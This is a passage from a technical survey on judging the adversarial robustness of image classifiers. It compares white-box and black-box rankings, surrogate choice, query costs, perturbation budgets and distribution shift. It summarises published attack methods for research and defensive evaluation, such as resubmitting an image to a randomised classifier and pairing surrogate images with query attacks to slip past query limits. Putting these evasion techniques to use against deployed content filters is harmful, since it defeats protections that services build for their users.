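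Randomness also creates a weakness. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who submits the same altered image repeatedly until the classifier gets it wrong. If the classifier labels the image correctly with probability p each time, it gets all N attempts right with probability pᴺ. With p at 99%, an attacker who tries 300 times has a 95% chance of at least one success. The attack takes no skill and requires only the classifier's labels. It suits a spammer or someone trying to unlock a stolen phone, for whom one success is enough.

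Lucas and colleagues recommend using the same noise for every query, so that the same image always gets the same answer. In their white-box tests, two of three randomised defences did almost as well with fixed noise, while the third fell from 88% to 67%. They didn't test whether fixed noise still obstructs score-based attacks. It may well not, since those defences rely on the noise differing between the images that the attacker compares.

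### When a tie-break is sound

Alfarra and colleagues' rule is reasonable, but their example would fail it on closer inspection. A deployer can rely on a black-box advantage to separate two classifiers if it meets these conditions:

- **The tie holds under adaptive attack.** AutoAttack made f and g look 18.7 points apart when their worst-case accuracy was the same. It could equally make two classifiers look level when they aren't.
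- **Both candidates have the same additions.** The anti-adversary layer, AAA and input noise all work with any trained network. If one candidate is ahead only because it comes with such an addition, the company can add it to the other.
- **The lead appears without scores.** It should hold under a label-only attack with plenty of queries and under transfer attacks from several surrogates, including the network inside any defence. How well such results agree across many models is a separate question.
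- **The attacks suit the defence.** Someone has to average out the noise or reverse the search where that might work, and the adapted attack should do better than the standard one.
- **The deployment allows the attacks in question.** A lead under score-based attack doesn't matter if the service returns only labels. If it has to return scores, the lead can matter even though it disappears under label-only attack, provided that the query limit is too low for label-only attacks to succeed.
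- **The remaining costs are similar.** These include clean accuracy, running time and the quality of the scores. For a randomised classifier, the evaluator should also submit each altered image as often as a real attacker could.

Some pairs of classifiers could meet all of these conditions, such as C and D from the previous section. Both fail in the worst case, but they give different labels, and C is much harder to fool by guessing. The company loses no worst-case robustness by choosing C.

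Exact ties are rare, so a company choosing a classifier will usually want to treat small differences as ties, but this can produce a circular ranking. Suppose classifiers A, B and C have worst-case accuracies of 60%, 61% and 62% and black-box accuracies of 80%, 75% and 70%, and the company counts any worst-case difference under 1.5 points as a tie. A then beats B on black-box accuracy, and B beats C in the same way. But C beats A on worst-case accuracy, because a 2-point difference is too large to count as a tie. The company can avoid this circle by first keeping every classifier within 1.5 points of the best worst-case accuracy, which leaves B and C, and then choosing the one with the higher black-box accuracy, which is B.

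## Do white-box rankings predict black-box rankings?

A black-box test takes more judgement than running AutoAttack, because the evaluator has to choose the surrogates and the query limit, among other things. A company would save a lot of work if the classifier with the better white-box score also did better against attackers without the weights. The example with ten inputs showed that this isn't guaranteed.

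Early studies mostly compared defences that failed both tests. Dong and colleagues' 2020 benchmark included both white-box and black-box attacks on many kinds of defence. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) tested nine defences against an attacker who could query the defence for labels and train a surrogate on them. When this attacker had all the original training data, seven of the nine raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less than 25 percentage points over an undefended network. One of the seven was k-Winners-Take-All, whose accuracy had also collapsed under adaptive white-box attack.

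Another of the nine, The Odds are Odd, flags an image if the network's scores react unusually when noise is added. White-box attackers had already found a way around it. Against black-box attackers with varying amounts of data, it still improved accuracy by an average of 19.3 points on CIFAR-10, but by only 2.3 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes.

Mahmood and colleagues warn that a defence can pass white-box tests and still fail black-box ones because of gradient masking. Their warning applies to measured white-box scores, not to true worst-case robustness.

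### Nine networks from RobustBench

*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) provides the best evidence on defences that do withstand white-box attacks. It used 5,000 ImageNet photographs and an L-infinity budget of 4/255, as RobustBench does. Its black-box attacks included ten transfer attacks, the score-based Square Attack, the decision-based SignFlip, and two hybrids, BASES and TREMBA, which combine surrogate models with queries.

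The first comparison used two copies of ResNet50, a common network of moderate size. Square's success rate was 79.04% on the ordinary copy and 16.06% on the adversarially trained one. The success rates of the two hybrid attacks also fell, from 81.08% to 2.83% for BASES and from 89.56% to 3.56% for TREMBA. With four times as much computation, their success rates against the adversarially trained copy were 2.56% and 5.24%.

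Square did worse than both hybrids on the ordinary network but several times better than them on the robust one. An evaluator who picked the black-box attack that worked best on ordinary networks would have made the robust network look almost invulnerable.

Djilani and colleagues then attacked nine robust networks of different designs. The table lists them by their RobustBench rank at the time. All columns after robust accuracy give attack success rates, so lower is better. MI-FGSM, one of the ten transfer attacks, used an ordinary network as its surrogate.

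| Place and network | Robust accuracy | AutoAttack | Square | SignFlip | MI-FGSM | BASES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Swin-L | 59.56% | 25.98% | 8.65% | 1.65% | 0.56% | 1.26% |
| 2. Ensemble (ConvNeXtV2-L and Swin-L) | 58.50% | 25.48% | – | – | 2.03% | 4.77% |
| 3. ConvNeXt-L | 58.48% | 25.95% | 8.56% | 1.42% | 0.49% | 1.16% |
| 5. Swin-B | 56.16% | 27.14% | 8.71% | 1.28% | 0.37% | 0.96% |
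| 7. ConvNeXt-B | 55.82% | 28.01% | 8.90% | 1.63% | 0.63% | 1.38% |
| 12. ViT-S with ConvStem | 48.08% | 34.76% | – | – | 0.89% | 1.55% |
| 17. WideResNet50-2 | 38.14% | 42.87% | 15.09% | 3.79% | 1.34% | 2.35% |
| 18. ResNet50 | 34.96% | 43.84% | 16.05% | 4.29% | 1.68% | 2.83% |
| 21. ResNet18 | 25.32% | 50.53% | 20.58% | 4.60% | 1.28% | 2.36% |

The four Swin and ConvNeXt networks that stand alone in the table come from one research team, which combined adversarial training with pretraining and heavy data augmentation (training on many edited copies of each image). The three ResNets come from another team and had plain adversarial training. Each of the fourteen black-box attacks fooled every ResNet more often than it fooled any of the four Swin and ConvNeXt networks.

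Of the four models, the larger versions have more than twice as many parameters as the smaller ones and do slightly better under AutoAttack, but black-box attacks work about equally well on all four.

### How closely do the orders agree?

Djilani and colleagues plot AutoAttack's success against that of the other attacks but don't give a correlation. The correlations below are new calculations from their figures. Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of n items in two lists:

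ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / ( n(n² − 1) )

Here d is the difference between an item's places in the two lists. Identical orders give ρ = 1, opposite orders give −1, and unrelated orders give about 0. Seven networks have figures for every attack, and each list ranks them from most to least often fooled. The three ResNets have the same places under AutoAttack and SignFlip, and the other four networks differ by one, two, two and one places. The squared differences add up to 10, so ρ = 1 − 60/336, or 0.82.

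| AutoAttack compared with | Seven networks | All nine networks |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 1.00 | – |
| BASES | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| SignFlip | 0.82 | – |
| MI-FGSM | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| TREMBA | 0.75 | 0.63 |

The perfect score for Square overstates how well AutoAttack rankings predict black-box rankings, because Square is one of the four attacks in AutoAttack. If Square fools a classifier on an image, that image will almost always count as a failure under AutoAttack too, so the two columns aren't independent measurements. AutoAttack's other three attacks would probably succeed on most of those images anyway, but a fair test of prediction needs an attack that AutoAttack doesn't contain.

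The score also depends on tiny differences. Square's success rates on the top four of the seven networks differ by at most 0.34 points, or 17 images out of 5,000. A new sample of 5,000 images would typically change each rate by about 0.4 points, although the four rates would partly move together. Under AutoAttack, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L are one or two images apart. They swap places if the white-box measure is robust accuracy instead of success rate, and the correlation then drops to 0.96 for Square and to 0.75 for SignFlip and MI-FGSM.

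Even a correlation of 0.8 is weak evidence that two tests rank all seven networks alike. If a black-box test separated the three ResNets from the other four networks but ordered the networks within each group at random, its correlation with AutoAttack would average 0.75. The correlations for SignFlip, MI-FGSM and the hybrids are all close to that. They support using a white-box score to choose between a ResNet and one of the other four networks, but give little reason to trust it for choosing between networks in the same group.

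Of the three ResNets in the bottom group, ResNet18 is the least robust to AutoAttack but the most robust to each of the ten transfer attacks.

All nine networks also get at least some of their robustness from adversarial training, so these correlations may not hold for other defences. For example, the anti-adversary layer improved results under score-based attack without improving the worst case. PubDef, which is trained against transfer attacks from public models, was not designed to withstand white-box attacks.

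### Success rates hide clean accuracy

Djilani and colleagues used success rates so that differences in clean accuracy wouldn't affect the comparison. But deployers care about clean accuracy, and including it changes the result.

We can roughly estimate clean accuracy from their two AutoAttack columns. If an attack succeeds on a share s of the images that a network first labels correctly, robust accuracy is clean accuracy times (1 − s). Clean accuracy is then about 51% for ResNet18, 62% for ResNet50, 67% for WideResNet50-2 and 79% for the ensemble. MI-FGSM fools few images, so accuracy under that attack is only slightly lower, at about 51%, 61%, 66% and 77%.

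ResNet18 therefore makes the most mistakes of the four under transfer attack, even though the attack succeeds on it least often. Across all nine networks, accuracy under MI-FGSM calculated this way has a correlation of about 0.9 with robust accuracy. The estimates are too rough to rank the top five, and most of the correlation arises because the more robust networks in this group are also better at labelling unaltered photographs.

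That isn't true of ordinary networks, which are usually more accurate on unaltered images than robust ones. MI-FGSM fooled the ordinary ResNet50 57.77% of the time, so even with perfect accuracy on unaltered images it would have kept at most 42% under attack, which is less than ResNet18 keeps. But a weaker attack, which adds the same fixed pattern to every image, fooled the ordinary network only 8.89% of the time. Under that attack, the ordinary network beats ResNet18 as long as its accuracy on unaltered images is above about 56%. AutoAttack results don't show this, because AutoAttack fools ordinary networks almost every time.

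### The ensemble in second place

The ensemble is the clearest exception to the white-box order. It ranked second on RobustBench, and AutoAttack succeeded on it less often than on any other network in the study. But seven of the twelve transfer and hybrid attacks fooled it more often than they fooled any other network, including the three ResNets that ranked fifteen or more places below it. Adding the ensemble to the other eight networks cuts the correlation between AutoAttack and MI-FGSM from 0.86 to 0.30.

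The ensemble mixes the outputs of a robust network and an ordinary one to recover clean accuracy. Djilani and colleagues suggest that the ordinary network makes the ensemble vulnerable to transfer attacks, because these attacks usually use ordinary networks as surrogates. An image that fools one ordinary network often fools another, and that can be enough to change the ensemble's answer.

Their later results support this explanation. They repeated eleven attacks with robust surrogates and compared the ensemble with Swin-L. All eleven attacks fooled the ensemble more often than Swin-L with ordinary surrogates, but eight fooled Swin-L more often with robust ones.

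LGV, one of the three exceptions, also fits the explanation. It trains its surrogate further before attacking, and this extra training removed all of the surrogate's robustness. LGV's success rate was 4.9% on the ensemble and 1.57% on Swin-L, about what one would expect from an ordinary surrogate.

The ensemble only partly fits Djilani and colleagues' claim that the pattern in their comparison of defences persists at larger budgets. At 16/255, MI-FGSM succeeds against it 6.23% of the time, compared with 10% to 12% for the three ResNets. The ensemble still does worse than the four networks from the leading team.

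### Which surrogate?

Replacing ordinary surrogates with robust ones raised attack success against robust targets by 6.42 percentage points on average. Against Swin-L, the top network in the study, the success rate of BASES rose from 1.26% to 12.55%, even though only the attacker's surrogates had changed.

Part of this increase may come from similarity between surrogate and target, because the robust surrogates for BASES included Swin-B, a smaller network of the same design from the same team. But MI-FGSM still rose from 0.51% to 8.94% when its only surrogate was a robust network of a different design, so the surrogate's robustness matters by itself.

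Robust surrogates lowered attack success against the ordinary ResNet50 by 35 points on average, and the success rate of BASES fell from 81.08% to 17.94%. The attacker therefore does best with a surrogate that resembles the target. An attacker who doesn't know whether the target is robust can prepare an image with each kind of surrogate and submit both, which takes only one extra query.

An evaluator can imitate this attacker by keeping each target's worst result across both kinds of surrogate:

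| Target | Highest success, ordinary surrogates | Highest success, robust surrogates | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 4.77% | 11.77% | 25.48% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 1.47% | 12.02% | 25.95% |
| Swin-L | 1.26% | 12.55% | 25.98% |
| ResNet18 | 4.06% | 14.40% | 50.53% |

The ensemble is the easiest of the four targets when the attacker uses only ordinary surrogates. When the attacker can use either kind, the ensemble is the hardest, and the black-box ranking matches AutoAttack's. The first three targets are less than a point apart, so the exact match means little. Still, it makes sense that a black-box ranking should move towards the white-box one as the attacker's surrogates improve, since having a perfect copy of the target would be equivalent to white-box access.

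The models also differ less under these transfer and hybrid attacks. AutoAttack succeeds about twice as often on ResNet18 as on Swin-L, but the best of these attacks succeeds only 1.15 times as often.

Other studies agree that the choice of surrogate matters but disagree on which to use. *Defense That Attacks* found that images made with adversarially trained surrogates lowered accuracy more than images from ordinary surrogates, on both ordinary and robust targets. This conflicts with RobustBlack's result for ordinary targets. *Defense That Attacks* used a different attack method and a budget of 16/255, four times as large as in RobustBlack's surrogate comparison, and either difference could explain the conflict. The two studies agree that robust surrogates work better against robust targets. In *Defense That Attacks*, these targets kept 48.09% accuracy against images from ordinary surrogates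 and less against images from robust ones.

The most robust surrogate doesn't necessarily produce the strongest attacks either. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 networks by accuracy under AutoAttack, took one surrogate from each tenth of the list, and ran nine attacks with each. The correlation between the surrogate's robustness and the attack's effect ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, though a moderate relationship could be hard to detect with only about ten surrogates. The finding is compatible with RobustBlack's because all 68 networks had some defence. Choosing a defended surrogate for a defended target may matter more than how good that defence is.

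The surrogate is therefore the first thing for a company to check in published transfer results. Wang and colleagues include five defences among their targets, but their default surrogate is an undefended ResNet-50. RobustBlack suggests that this choice makes adversarially trained targets look safer than they would be against an attacker who downloaded a robust network to use as the surrogate.

### Networks that tie in the worst case

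Black-box results can still differ between ordinary networks that tie at zero under white-box attack. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compares 29 query attacks and 30 transfer attacks. In one experiment, each of twelve ordinary ImageNet networks served as the surrogate for attacks on all twelve, including itself. None could resist an attack made with its own weights. A transfer attack's success depended heavily on how well the surrogate and target matched, rather than on the target alone.

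Similarity in design did not reliably predict which pairs of networks images would transfer well between. Images transferred well between ConvNeXt and Swin networks, although ConvNeXt uses small sliding filters and Swin uses attention, which lets distant parts of an image influence each other directly. Zheng and colleagues found a better predictor, Adversarial Divergence, which compares the changes that fool each network. Pairs with lower divergence had higher transfer rates. They also found, as Djilani and colleagues later did, that images transfer better between networks trained in the same way.

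Query attacks don't need a surrogate, so their results reflect the target itself more closely. Zheng and colleagues divided the average number of queries by the success rate, so a higher figure means a harder target. ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16 were harder than ResNet-50 and VGG-19 under most attacks. Inception-V3, an older network, matched ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16 under some attacks and occasionally did better. These results are fairly good evidence that query attacks will defeat ResNet-50 sooner than ConvNeXt-T, but they don't give one fixed order for all five models.

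### The rest of the attacker

An evaluator has to specify more than the surrogate. Suya and colleagues reviewed 164 black-box attacks and sorted them by whether the attacker can query the target, what the target returns, how closely the attacker's data match the target's training data, and how much data the attacker has. The combinations researchers study most aren't always the most likely to occur. Many real services return scores for only the top few labels, but researchers have published only one attack designed for that case.

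Whether the target returns scores or only labels can affect black-box robustness more than which classifier the company picks. In tests where the attacker wanted one particular wrong label, the best label-only attack succeeded 20% of the time within 10,000 queries, while attacks that had access to every score succeeded almost every time.

Combining surrogates with a query attack can also greatly reduce the number of queries an attacker needs. Suya and colleagues first tried adversarial images made on four surrogates and used Square only where those images failed. The average number of queries fell from 2,317 with Square alone to 117, with 100% success in both cases. A limit of 500 queries might look like good protection against an attacker who uses only Square, but it would do very little against one who also has the surrogates.

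They also criticise the habit of giving every transfer attack the same number of steps, since real attackers care about time. When they instead allowed each attack 30 minutes per batch, two attacks swapped places because one ran almost twice as fast. One attack's success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80% when it ran for longer.

RobustBlack's transfer attacks mostly took ten steps, and more steps would probably have raised their success only slightly. At 16/255, taking five times as many steps raised MI-FGSM's success on the adversarially trained ResNet50 only from 10.52% to 12.67%. Suya and colleagues likewise found that success against a robust network peaked after around ten steps.

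A bigger limitation is that RobustBlack's surrogates were trained on the same collection of photographs as its targets. Suya and colleagues cite evidence that transfer attacks can become much weaker when the surrogate's and target's training data don't overlap. A company that trained its classifier on private images may therefore face weaker transfer attacks than these figures suggest, unless it fine-tuned a public model.

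### What a query costs

Query limits usually count every query equally, but the limits themselves differ between attacks. RobustBlack allowed 1,000 queries per image for Square and SignFlip, while the default settings imply about 4,000 for TREMBA and about 20 for BASES. Comparing the attacks by success rate is therefore unfair, although success rates under any one limit can still be used to compare targets.

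Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, point out that the number of queries is also a poor measure of cost when the classifier is a security filter. Someone who uploads a harmless picture to a social network pays almost nothing. Someone who uploads a picture that the filter flags as forbidden may lose the account. They define the cost of an attack as:

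cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

Q_total is the total number of queries, and c₀ is the base cost of each one. Q_flagged is the number of queries that the classifier labels as forbidden, and c_flagged is the penalty for each of those. A flagged query counts in both terms. Queries that the classifier wrongly labels as forbidden, such as a photograph of a puppy, also count as flagged.

The two counts can differ a lot between attacks. When Debenedetti and colleagues tested the existing attacks on an ImageNet network, treating the correct label as the forbidden one, 50% to 84% of the queries were flagged, depending on the attack.

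The same measure can reverse the order of two classifiers. Suppose that fooling classifier E takes 400 queries, of which 300 are flagged, and fooling classifier F takes 2,000, of which 100 are flagged. F is the harder target if all queries cost the same. The attacks cost the same when

400·c₀ + 300·c_flagged = 2,000·c₀ + 100·c_flagged,

which gives c_flagged = 8·c₀. If the penalty for a flagged query is more than eight times the base cost, E is the harder target. For a service that suspends accounts after a few forbidden uploads, the real ratio could be in the hundreds or thousands.

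These costs depend on how easily an attacker can open new accounts, and companies rarely know them exactly. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators report both counts, so that each company can apply its own costs. A success rate after 1,000 queries, like RobustBlack's figures for Square and SignFlip, doesn't show how many of those queries would have set off an alarm.

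## Do rankings survive a change of perturbation, attack or test sample?

A white-box score, which assumes the attacker has the model's weights, depends on the perturbation budget, the norm, the set of attacks and the set of test images. Changing any of these can change how classifiers rank. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) found that 12 of 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020 gave results for only one budget.

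### Robustness curves

Risse and colleagues recommend comparing classifiers by their robustness curves. A robustness curve gives the share of inputs that an attacker could make the classifier mislabel, for every budget ε:

R(ε) = 1 − RA(f, ε)

At a budget of zero, the curve equals the ordinary error rate. It cannot fall as the budget grows, because a larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows. Since attacks can miss failures, the true curve may be higher than the measured one.

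The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 images on which five networks failed under an L-infinity gradient attack. Lower is better.

| Training | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.60 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Adversarial | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Robust loss | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| MMR + adversarial | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| MMR-UNIV | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

Robust-loss training minimises a provable upper bound on the loss an attacker could cause. Maximum margin regularisation (MMR) pushes the boundaries between labels away from the training images, and MMR-UNIV does this for several norms at once.

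Adversarial training is the best method at 1/255 and the worst of the four robust methods at 8/255. It leads robust-loss training by 5 points at the smallest budget, but trails it by 11 and 19 points at the two larger ones. The gap between adversarial training and MMR-UNIV at 8/255 is much less convincing, because the rounded figures differ by only one point.

The ranking of two classifiers can flip more than once as the perturbation budget grows. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two finite sets of budgets that don't overlap, there is a data set and a pair of classifiers where one classifier has the lower robust error at every budget in the first set and the other does at every budget in the second.

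Suppose, for example, that each input is a single number. Classifier P gives the label 1 to any input of 0 or more, and Q to any input of 10 or more. The correct label is 0 for two inputs at −1.5, and 1 for one input at 10.5 and two at 12.5. Both classifiers label all five inputs correctly when the inputs are unperturbed.

| Budget | Failures of P | Failures of Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
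| 3 | 2 | 3 |

P leads at budgets of 1 and 3, and Q leads at 2. The inputs near P's boundary are far from Q's boundary, so anyone constructing the data can shape the two curves separately. The proof uses the same idea with more inputs. It shows that results at a few budgets can't guarantee the ranking at other budgets, but it doesn't show how often the rankings of real classifiers switch.

The networks in the CIFAR-10 table are also small and old, with only two convolutional layers each. The adversarially trained one has 8% accuracy at 8/255, compared with 73.71% for the leading network on RobustBench.

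The curves of current networks can cross too. The mixed classifier on RobustBench, which combines an accurate network with a robust one, is more accurate than the leading network at a budget of zero and less accurate at 8/255, so their measured curves must cross in between. A company that expects changes of only 1/255 or 2/255 can't tell from these two points which classifier would be more accurate for it.

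Full curves take a lot of computation for large networks because the evaluator has to search for the smallest change to each image that fools the network. But they can also reveal training that is fitted too closely to one budget. On two of four data sets, Risse and colleagues found that the curve of an MMR network changed slope at about the budget used in training. A test only at that budget would miss any sharp rise in errors just beyond it.

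The budget also has to suit the data. In a sample of German traffic signs, Risse and colleagues found two images with different correct labels that were 0.07 apart in the L-infinity norm. An image halfway between them is about 9/255 from each. At that budget, no classifier can be robust on both, because it would have to give the halfway image two different labels. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the smallest distance between images with different labels was 0.88, so a budget of 0.3 doesn't create this conflict.

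### Changing the norm

Linear classifiers show why a change of norm can reverse a ranking. A linear classifier multiplies each colour value by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. If the total is a distance m from the threshold, the smallest change that moves it to the threshold has size

m / Σ|wᵢ| in the L-infinity norm, and m / √(Σwᵢ²) in the L2 norm.

Suppose one classifier uses a single colour value of a CIFAR-10 image, and that value is 0.2 from the classifier's threshold. Another adds up all 3,072 values, and the total is 61.4 from that classifier's threshold.

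| Classifier | L-infinity change needed | L2 change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Single value | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Sum of all values | 0.02 | 1.11 |
| Usual budget | 0.031 (8/255) | 0.50 |

With the usual budgets, the first classifier resists every L-infinity change but fails under an L2 change, while the second does the opposite. An L-infinity attacker can change every input value at once, which is most useful against a classifier that relies on all of them.

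Risse and colleagues saw a reversal of this kind between two trained networks. An MMR network trained for the L2 norm beat MMR-UNIV at an L-infinity budget of 2/255 but lost to it at an L2 budget of 0.1. Training a network for a norm therefore doesn't guarantee that it will rank first in that norm, so a company can't rely on a description of the training instead of testing.

### Changing the attack

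*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) shows how much an overall ranking can depend on the choice of attack. It scores 326 ImageNet networks on nine qualities, including clean accuracy, size, resistance to image corruption and calibration (how well confidence matches accuracy).

They measured adversarial robustness with two gradient attacks at 8/255, one-step FGSM and ten-step PGD. They divided the accuracy under each attack by clean accuracy and took the geometric mean of the two ratios. This gives higher scores than a worst-case measure would. A network that keeps 40% of its clean accuracy under FGSM and 10% under PGD scores 20%, although an attacker could choose PGD and leave it with only 10%.

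Their overall score, QUBA, measures how far a network is from the average on each quality:

QUBA = Σ wᵢ · (sᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here sᵢ is the network's score on quality i, and μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation across the networks, leaving out the top and bottom tenth. The weight wᵢ is one third for each of the three kinds of robustness, one half for each of two qualities related to learning shortcuts, and one for the rest, so adversarial robustness makes up one eighteenth of the total weight. Size and calibration error count negatively.

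Hesse and colleagues then replaced the two gradient attacks with AutoAttack. The rank correlation between the old and new robustness scores was 0.64. The mean score fell from 0.2 to 0.04 and the standard deviation from 0.11 to 0.03, because the scores of nearly all networks without adversarial training dropped sharply.

This gave adversarial robustness far more influence on the overall score. The new leader, an adversarially trained ConvNeXt-B, had an adversarial robustness of 0.72, about 23 standard deviations above the mean. Even with a weight of one eighteenth, this contributed roughly 1.3 of the model's 1.45 QUBA points. With the original mean and standard deviation, it would have contributed about 0.26. The number of adversarially trained models in the top five rose from zero to five.

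Hesse and colleagues conclude that AutoAttack isn't the most suitable test for their benchmark, and note that different weights would fix the problem. They are right that the scoring method is part of the problem, since dividing by a tiny standard deviation would give too much influence to any strength that few networks have. But the original attacks also seem to have been too weak for some networks. One training recipe, A1, raised average adversarial robustness from 0.12 to 0.47 under the original test, close to the 0.52 of a separate group of adversarially trained networks. Under AutoAttack, the A1 networks scored 0.05 and the adversarially trained group scored 0.68.

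The perturbation budget may have changed along with the attack. AutoAttack should be harder than the original test at the same budget, yet the adversarially trained networks did better under it, which suggests that its budget was smaller. If so, the collapse of the A1 networks is more striking. Someone who relied on the original test could mistake a longer, more elaborate training run for a defence.

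The choice of networks mattered much less than the choice of attack. When Hesse and colleagues recalculated the means and standard deviations from random samples of 100 networks, the resulting overall rankings had an average correlation of 0.97.

### Attacks that the training did not include

Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, tested 16 CIFAR-10 networks against nine types of attack, including changes of colour, small shifts of pixels and changes bounded by three different norms. Each type had 20 strengths, for a total of 180 attacks. To allow for some attacks being harder than others, they compared each network f with a specialist, a ResNet-18 trained against the attack a in question:

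competitiveness ratio = 100 × Acc(f, a) / Acc(specialist, a)

The average and the minimum of this ratio gave different rankings. The three networks with the highest minimums ranked fourth to sixth by average. The highest average was 67.76, but the highest minimum was 3.30, so every network did worse than random guessing against at least one attack.

The minimum ratio over all 180 attacks is a poor way to choose among these networks. The top network by the minimum has 72.47% clean accuracy, while the runner-up on the average has 91.79%. A deployer who followed the minimax rule would give up 19 points of clean accuracy to gain at most 3.3 points in the minimum ratio. The attacks also include an L-infinity budget of 0.1, more than three times 8/255, so the minimum partly reflects perturbations much larger than the usual tests allow.

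Dai and colleagues included two networks with the same design and the same training method, which then led RobustBench. One was trained against L-infinity changes and the other against L2 changes. The L2 network came second in the average ranking and the L-infinity network came seventh. But the L-infinity network had the best result of all 16 against elastic attacks, which warp the image, so the L2 network wasn't better against every unfamiliar attack.

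*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-UA, a similar test for larger photographs. Its main score is average accuracy under eight white-box attacks that defenders may not train on. Some simulate snow or pixelation, one changes the image in its JPEG-compressed form, and another, Kaleidoscope, overlays coloured polygons.

The table compares accuracy under an L-infinity attack at 4/255 with the average over the eight attacks. The last two columns are new calculations that leave out one attack at a time.

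| Network | L-infinity | Eight attacks | Without JPEG | Without Kaleidoscope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-base, L-infinity training | 58.0% | 22.3% | 20.0% | 25.2% |
| ViT-base, L-infinity training | 57.1% | 25.8% | 22.0% | 28.3% |
| ResNet-50, L-infinity training | 38.9% | 10.0% | 10.4% | 11.3% |
| ResNet-50, L2 training | 34.1% | 13.9% | 10.2% | 15.8% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | 15.3% | 27.7% | 29.6% | 25.1% |
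| ResNet-50, ordinary | 0.0% | 1.6% | 1.8% | 1.8% |

DINOv2 learned from a large collection of unlabelled photographs without adversarial training. It is far behind four of the other networks under the L-infinity attack but ahead of all of them on the eight-attack average. The two adversarially trained ResNets also swap order between the two measures. Kaufmann and colleagues cite such results as evidence that robustness to unforeseen attacks is distinct from L-infinity robustness, and recommend L2 training as the stronger baseline.

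Each reversal depends on a single attack. Under the JPEG attack, the L2-trained ResNet kept 39.7% accuracy and the L-infinity-trained one only 6.9%. Without that attack, the L-infinity network is slightly ahead. DINOv2 ranks first because of the Kaleidoscope attack, under which it kept 46.2% accuracy and the ViT-base network 8.1%. These rankings therefore depend on the choice of eight attacks, much as an ordinary robustness ranking depends on the choice of norm. Both adversarially trained ResNets, however, beat the ordinary one in every column.

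In an earlier version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) varied the training budget instead. They trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet categories and scored them on a scale where 100 roughly matches the best result from training against the attack being tested.

| L-infinity training budget | Clean accuracy | L-infinity score | Six unforeseen attacks |
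|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Networks trained at larger perturbation sizes, up to 4/255, are more robust to both L-infinity changes and unforeseen attacks. Between 4/255 and 16/255, the L-infinity score rises by another 17 points, but the score on unforeseen attacks falls by almost 5. A company that chose the network with the highest L-infinity score would get one that does worse on unforeseen attacks and clean images than the network trained at 4/255.

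### Changing the photographs

A classifier may also receive images that differ from its test images for reasons other than an attack, such as fog, blur or a new camera. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, attacked 706 robust networks on images with 23 kinds of such differences. They also tested the networks on the original images with six attacks not used in training.

Robustness fell sharply under the data shifts, by an average of 18 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The networks' ranking mostly held, however, and Li and colleagues report a strong linear relationship between robustness on the original images and robustness under many of the shifts. Robustness to norm-bounded changes was only weakly related to robustness to other kinds of change.

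The paper lists 20 of the CIFAR-10 networks in detail. A new calculation from these networks' scores gives a rank correlation of 0.96 between robustness on the original images and on the shifted ones. The correlation between robustness on the original images and robustness to the six unfamiliar attacks is 0.73. Li and colleagues chose which networks to list and highlighted some with unusually large changes of rank, so the correlations for the full set could differ.

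| Network | Original rank | Original images | Shifted images | Unfamiliar attacks | Rank after both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDM, large version | 1 | 70.7% | 44.4% | 35.8% | 2 |
| AS | 2 | 69.5% | 43.3% | 46.7% | 1 |
| HAT | 22 | 60.9% | 35.1% | 30.2% | 57 |
| AWP | 26 | 60.1% | 38.2% | 31.3% | 27 |
| HE | 70 | 53.8% | 32.4% | 46.2% | 3 |

HE's jump from 70th to third comes entirely from the unfamiliar attacks. Its accuracy on shifted images is 12 points below BDM's, so a company worried about new cameras has no reason to prefer it. Leaving HE out raises the correlation for unfamiliar attacks from 0.73 to 0.88. Nobody adapted the attacks to HE, so a company that expects unfamiliar attacks should check HE for gradient masking before relying on its score.

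HAT's robustness drops by 46 points when the images contain Gaussian noise, compared with an average drop of 9. A company with noisy cameras could easily miss this weakness if it looked only at the standard test.

The data shifts also bring the leading networks closer together. The five networks ranked third to seventh on the original images score between 66.0% and 67.7% on those images, but between 42.3% and 42.7% on the shifted ones. The high correlation comes mainly from differences between strong and weak networks, so it is little help in choosing among these five.

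### How much of a lead is luck?

Even if the budget, attack and type of image stay the same, another sample of images would give slightly different scores. For a robust accuracy p measured on n images, the standard error, the typical size of this random variation, is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n ).

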